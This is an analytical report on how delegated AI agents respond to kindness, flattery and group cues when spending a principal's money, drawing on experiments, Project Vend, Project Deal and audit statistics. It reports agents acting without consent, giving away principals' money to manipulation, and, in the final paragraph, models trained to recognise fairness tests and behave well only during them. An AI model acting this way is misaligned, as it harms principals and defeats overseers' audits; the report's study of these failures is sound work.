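People now let models act for them in ordinary transactions. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the user's connected accounts. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan in December 2026. Meta's rival assistant, Muse, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

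In the economic games, a generous model gave up its own imaginary points. But when a model decides for a principal (the person or organisation it acts for), it gives away the principal's money if it is generous.

Both companies ask for the user's consent at important moments. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and a separate system stops Muse before consequential steps. These checks may not always work. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a seller's allegation that Muse agreed on a price, shared his home address and arranged a pickup without asking him.

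Approval also comes late, after the model has decided which sellers to consider or how much to concede. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests rearranging shifts at a volunteer event as one use. A model that had read the organiser's emails could give the best shifts to volunteers who had been friendly to the organiser, and the organiser might approve the new schedule without noticing.

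### Three delegation experiments

Leng and Yuan ran the most direct tests of how cues affect such decisions. They used GPT-4, LLaMA 3 70B and Mixtral, which developers have since replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the first experiment, the model played a customer service chatbot for one of ten streaming companies, such as Netflix or Spotify. A customer complained about a 24-hour outage, and the model chose how many hours of free service to offer. GPT-4 offered between 0.87 and 1.24 standard deviations more when the prompt added that the customer had praised the company online or had a connection to it. Mixtral offered about half a standard deviation more. Leng and Yuan give no effect sizes for LLaMA 3 70B.

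In the second, the model represented one of twelve brands and set an influencer's commission rate. This table shows how each piece of information changed the rate, in standard deviations, compared with a first-time collaboration:

| What the influencer had done | GPT-4 | Mixtral | LLaMA 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised the brand's product | +0.84 | +0.81 | +0.98 |
| Praised other brands' products | +0.58 | +1.01 | +0.98 |
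| Criticised the brand's product | −0.52 | −1.49 | −0.82 |
| Criticised other brands' products | −1.46 | −0.96 | +0.56 |

In the third, the model played a team leader at one of 15 companies. The leader and a team member had contributed equally to a project and earned a $1,000 bonus, and the model decided how much to give the team member. GPT-4 gave far more to someone who had often helped the leader, an effect of 4.61 standard deviations. LLaMA 3 70B gave more to a helpful colleague than to one who had given the leader a smaller share (2.61 standard deviations). It also distinguished between people who had treated other colleagues well and those who had treated them badly (2.37). Mixtral's allocations did not change significantly with any of the cues.

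Standardised effects like these can look large because a model's answers vary little. The effect of 4.61 would equal $46 if the standard deviation of GPT-4's allocations were $10, and $277 if it were $60.

### Where the results conflict

A shared identity raised GPT-4's compensation offers but had no significant effect on how it divided the bonus. The prompts may explain the difference, because the "shared identity" sentences in the compensation experiment also described benefits to the company. One customer regularly recommended new hires to the company, and another came from a university that was its research partner. GPT-4 may have offered these customers more because they were useful to the company, which would be closer to reciprocity than to group favouritism.

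The sentences for the bonus experiment seem to have been simpler, describing the two people as sharing a department, a home town, a college, hobbies or a professional network. The appendix prints these sentences with the influencer prompts, but the paper reports results for shared affiliation only in the bonus experiment. The bonus also had an obvious fair answer, $500 each, while there is no obvious number of free hours that compensates for an outage. Without a clear standard, a model may rely more on other information about the customer.

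The commission results are harder to explain. GPT-4 cut the rate more for criticising other brands than for criticising the brand it represented, Mixtral did the opposite, and LLaMA 3 70B paid more to influencers who had criticised other brands. In the prompt, the influencer had criticised brands "they collaborate with". GPT-4 may have treated this as disloyalty to business partners, and LLaMA 3 70B may have treated it as honesty or as a blow to competitors. A commission is a price as well as a reward, so a brand might offer a critic more to win them over.

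The comparison for GPT-4 is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports stronger statistical significance for the effect of −0.52 than for the effect of +0.58, which shouldn't happen if the samples were the same size.

Mixtral responded to every cue about influencers and to none about colleagues. A company that chose a model because it rewarded loyalty in one of these tasks would therefore have had little idea how the model would behave in another.

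### Why "no significant difference" does not mean fair

Leng and Yuan conclude from the bonus experiment that group affiliation did not bias GPT-4 or LLaMA 3 70B. A non-significant result can't establish this, because a small or noisy test can easily miss a real bias.

Suppose a model gives $20 more to colleagues from the leader's home town, and its allocations have a standard deviation of $60. An experiment with 15 decisions in each condition would detect this difference only about one time in seven. If the experiment measured a difference of exactly $20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −$25 to +$65. The result would not be significant, and it would be compatible both with no bias and with a bias of $65 per bonus.

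To support a claim of fairness, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first decide how large a difference they would tolerate, then test whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. In their game, a "requester" model tried to raise money from a "holder" model that had $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. The requester appealed on behalf of one identifiable person in half of the games and a group in crisis in the other half.

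The requesters raised 19.8% of the money for the individual and 22.0% for the group. The 1,049 games were enough to rule out any effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50, but not an effect of 0.15. A company would need similar limits for Leng and Yuan's result on shared affiliation before relying on it.

### Which cues should count

Three questions help to decide whether a model should respond to a cue:

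- Whom did the kindness benefit: the principal, the model or a third party?
- Is the cue a legitimate ground for this decision?
- Could the counterpart produce it cheaply?

The answers depend on the decision:

| Decision | A cue that should usually count | A cue that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Documented work on the project | Sharing a home town with the manager |
| Refunds | How much service the customer lost | The customer's praise for the company |
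| Purchasing | On-time deliveries in the buyer's own records | Being the first seller to reply |
| Negotiation | An offer that beats the market price | Flattery or a show of anger |

In Leng and Yuan's bonus experiment, both people had contributed equally to the project, so past help did not make either more deserving for their work on it. If the help benefited the company, the company might reasonably reward it, but perhaps not from this bonus. If it was a personal favour to the leader, a larger share would use the company's money to return that favour. A model can't decide whether to give the larger share without knowing whether it acts for the leader or the company.

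**Refunds.** Every subscriber in the compensation experiment lost the same 24 hours. Praise may have helped the company, but it did not make the outage worse for the person who wrote it. Leng and Yuan's prompt presented the praise as a fact, but in a real chat a customer could easily and falsely claim to have left a good review. A loyalty scheme with published rules is easier to defend because every customer can find out what earns the reward, and the company can check who qualifies.

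When a model makes purchases for someone else, a supplier's record with that buyer is a good reason to prefer the supplier and can help show how large the preference should be. Suppose one supplier delivers on time 95% of the time, another does so 80% of the time, and a late delivery costs the buyer $200. The more reliable supplier saves the buyer $30 on average (15% of $200), so it is worth paying up to $30 more. A model that pays $50 more gives the supplier $20 of the buyer's money beyond what the added reliability is worth. By the same calculation, a shared group label that predicts nothing about delivery doesn't justify paying any more.

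In a negotiation, an apparent concession may cost the other side nothing. A seller who hopes to get $80 can ask for $120 and then drop to $100. If the buyer's model reciprocates by raising its offer from $70 to $90, and the seller accepts, the model's principal pays $10 more than the seller had hoped for. Courtesy toward the model doesn't require even an apparent concession, and it doesn't benefit the principal.

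### Cheap cues in markets and negotiations

The clearest example of customers exploiting a model comes from a small shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded Claude into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. They also persuaded it to hand out many discount codes and give some items away. Claude offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they made up about 99% of its customers, which amounted to cutting prices for nearly everyone. It isn't clear that Claude was reciprocating kindness or favouring colleagues, but a shop owner would have lost the money either way.

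Experiments on displayed emotion have had mixed results. In *EvoEmo* (2025), model buyers that kept displaying anger or disgust often got better prices than buyers with no assigned emotion, apparently because the sellers conceded more. Sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Pro barely reacted to these fixed emotions but remained vulnerable to buyers that adapted the emotions they displayed during the negotiation.

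*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) found that angry buyers reached a deal only 0.39% of the time, compared with 28.91% for happy buyers, but happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones. The two studies are compatible if anger gets a model concessions but also makes it more likely to reject offers. Luca and colleagues found that the buyer's emotion mainly affected whether it accepted or rejected an offer. So a principal could lose a good deal because of their own agent's tone, not only the counterpart's.

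*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) takes a more optimistic view. It argues that AI negotiators can stay warm towards a hostile counterpart and firm in the face of emotional appeals, because they lack human emotional limits. They can also begin each negotiation without resentment from the last one. This may be true of a model's manner, but a negotiator can keep the same tone while lowering its price. The concessions in *EvoEmo* suggest that a steady personality is not enough to protect the principal.

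Cues unrelated to kindness or group membership can also distort a decision. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for AI agents, every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Even GPT-4.1, which considered a wider range of proposals than the others, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring a contractor. A buyer that behaves like this rewards sellers for responding quickly and gives them little reason to be reliable.

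Ratings should be harder to fake than flattery, but sellers can exploit them too. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Only the sellers knew a product's true quality before the sale. With ratings as the only safeguard, sellers misrepresented their products. The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, known as a warrant, which they would lose if a buyer successfully challenged it. The seller's profit was:

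profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − any deposit lost

Suppose a high-quality item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a poor one costs $2 (these figures are invented). An honest seller earns $4, and one who passes off the poor item as good earns $8. If the dishonest seller offers a $5 deposit and forfeits it when the buyer challenges the claim, that profit falls to $3. An honest seller loses nothing by offering the deposit, so it is a more credible signal than a promise.

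Warrants reduced deception in the simulation, but they depend on buyers being willing to pay a fee to challenge a claim. They also suit claims that someone can check, such as a product's quality. A deposit would be much harder to attach to the claim that a supplier is a loyal friend of the company.

### The holder matters more than the request

Sadab and colleagues' results suggest that a company trying to protect its model from manipulation should pay more attention to the model itself than to filtering out manipulative messages. They had 15 agents play against one another, both as the holder of the money and as the requester. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent requested it explained 2%. Some of this gap came from a few extreme agents. Without the two that the researchers had trained to persuade and the three that never lost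 a game, the figures were 22% and 4%.

The holders that lost least tended to refuse the opening request. Holders went on to give away everything in 4% of games when their first concession was $5 or less, compared with 95% when it was over $50.

Training could change this behaviour greatly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations, the kind of data a company might use to build a sales or fundraising assistant. As a holder, the model then gave away 84% of its money, up from 12%. The training data contained no instructions to be generous, but the assistant turned down a request in almost none of the conversations. A company that adapts a model for sales should therefore test it again before letting it approve refunds.

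An agent that always refused would get a perfect score in this game, because holders had nothing to gain from giving. But a customer service agent that always refused would deny refunds to people who were entitled to them. The game doesn't measure the useful skill, which is telling valid claims from invalid ones.

### The case for responding to conduct

The best argument for sensitivity is that past conduct helps predict future conduct. A buyer who ignores a supplier's missed deadlines will probably suffer more of them. Rewarding reliable partners can also encourage them to stay reliable, and refusing to deal with abusive ones can protect the principal and discourage the abuse.

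But incentives only work if people know about them. If a model takes $20 off a colleague's bonus because of something in an old email, the colleague may never learn why, and so have no reason to behave differently. The deterrence argument therefore supports rules that a company announces in advance much more than it supports a model's unprompted reactions.

Warmth may also serve a principal who mainly wants an agreement. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between AI negotiators in which warmer agents reached deals more often, while more dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made. But a model can be friendly to every seller and still buy from the cheapest, rather than pay more to a seller for being warm.

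### The case against

A model that favours some groups may make the same kind of biased decision in thousands of companies, whereas a biased manager affects only one team. Someone from an unpopular group could then meet the same small disadvantage wherever they applied or worked. Defenders of sensitivity can make a good case for using a tested model, because people are biased too and a model is easier to test and correct, but that doesn't justify letting the model respond to group labels.

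Many cues about conduct are hearsay. The colleague who "spoke badly of you to management" may have raised a legitimate concern, or may not have spoken at all. A human manager could ask the colleague, but a model dividing a bonus usually has only the sentence in its prompt. A company might reasonably pause a payment after a credible complaint of fraud, so ignoring every unverified report would be too strict. A temporary step that someone can review is easier to justify than a permanent cut in pay.

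If a model gave better terms to people who were kind to it, people would soon learn to manipulate it by faking kindness. Screening out cues that are easy to fake would help, but it could also disadvantage honest people who have no other evidence to offer, such as new suppliers without a track record. A small trial order would let a new supplier build a record at little risk to the buyer.

**Loss to the principal.** A generous agent can cost its principal money without the principal noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. In two of the four versions of the market, each person was randomly assigned the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.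 Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees gave Haiku's and Opus's deals nearly the same fairness rating, 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents can lose significant amounts of money to stronger ones. These results suggest that a principal's satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent resisted the pull to reciprocate kindness, though neither shows that the weaker agents lost because they reciprocated it. The models that offered more to human counterparts in ultimatum games could also lose their principals money without the principals noticing.

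Telling an agent to be tougher may not solve the problem. Some employees in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain aggressively. After accounting for these employees' higher asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on what they earned or paid, though with so few participants it could have missed a modest effect.

The case for sensitivity is strongest when the counterpart's conduct affected the principal, is relevant to the decision, and appears in records the counterpart can't easily alter. The case is weak for sensitivity to group labels, or to praise or friendliness directed at the model.

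### Developers' rules and the law

Developers have published some guidance on whose interests a model should serve. Under the constitution Anthropic released in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but not represent that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and by default gives no authority to instructions in a web page or another party's message.

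These rules exclude some obvious failures, such as treating a seller's "accept this price" as an order. They don't settle how much weight a model should give to the seller's help last month, because that help is information, not an instruction. Being considerate could mean writing a polite refusal or paying a few dollars more, so a principal who cares which one the model does has to specify it.

Discrimination law adds firmer limits, although it covers only certain groups. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating in pay by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether a manager or a model makes the decision. The list does not include home town or college, but if favouring people from one town or college disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, the employer may have to show that the practice is job-related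 and necessary for the business. That would be difficult for a bonus that depends on the leader's home town. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to deprioritise cases of this kind, but employees can still bring their own.

Customers and influencers are usually not employees, so Title VII doesn't normally protect them. Section 1981, another federal law, prohibits only intentional race discrimination in contracts. Giving alumni of one university more free streaming may therefore be lawful but unfair.

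Leng and Yuan left negative cues out of the compensation experiment because they thought penalising customers for criticism or lacking a connection would risk discrimination. The cues they did include raise the same concern. If connected customers get 48 free hours and everyone else gets 24, it makes little difference to an unconnected customer whether the company calls this a reward or a penalty.

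### How to audit a model

A company can test for this kind of favouritism with a paired audit. It compares the average allocations from prompts that differ only in one cue, such as the team member's home town. The number of decisions it needs depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of decisions in each condition, σ is the standard deviation of the allocations and Δ is the difference. z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), z₂ is 0.84.

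Suppose the company wants to detect a difference of $20, and the allocations have a standard deviation of $60. It then needs n = 2 × 2.8² × 60² / 20², or about 141 decisions per condition and 282 in total. Detecting a $10 difference would take four times as many. If the company wants to show that any bias is smaller than $20, it needs an equivalence test, which takes about 154 decisions per condition if the true bias is zero.

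The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but runs of the same prompt share its wording, which can change the effect of a cue. Suppose that the true effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $15. The uncertainty (standard error) in the average effect is then:

√(15² / number of wordings + 2 × 60² / n)

With one wording and 141 decisions per condition, this is about $17. Spreading the same number of decisions over ten wordings reduces it to less than $9. Extra runs of a single wording could never bring it below $15, however many the company added. To get back to 80% power with ten wordings, the company would need roughly 250 decisions per condition.

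The audit must also record who receives each outcome. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of refund requests from alumni of the chief executive's university and from other customers. When it cannot see customers' universities, it approves 60% of the requests from each group. When it can, it approves 75% of those from alumni and 45% of those from the others. The total number of approvals is the same in both cases, so counting them would not reveal the change, just as counts of compliments did not reveal the group bias in Lee's simulations.

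A model should sometimes treat people differently because of their conduct. A purchasing model, for example, should respond to a supplier's missed deliveries. The company could test whether the model considers the source of such a claim with two prompts, one where the buyer's own records report the missed deliveries and one where a rival supplier alleges them. A model that reacts equally to both is giving too much weight to the rival's allegation.

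Chen and colleagues propose making such tests part of formal certification. They suggest that regulators could require any model that allocates benefits to treat people the same whatever their identity. A certificate would cover a particular model, prompt, set of tools and use, and would expire or require a new test when any of these changed. Developers whose models passed could receive some legal protection if the model later caused harm.

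A developer might train a model to recognise these tests and behave fairly only during them. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues would keep the exact payoffs and wordings secret and vary them widely. They would also look for models that give the same fair-looking answer whatever the payoffs, which may mean the model has recognised the game.
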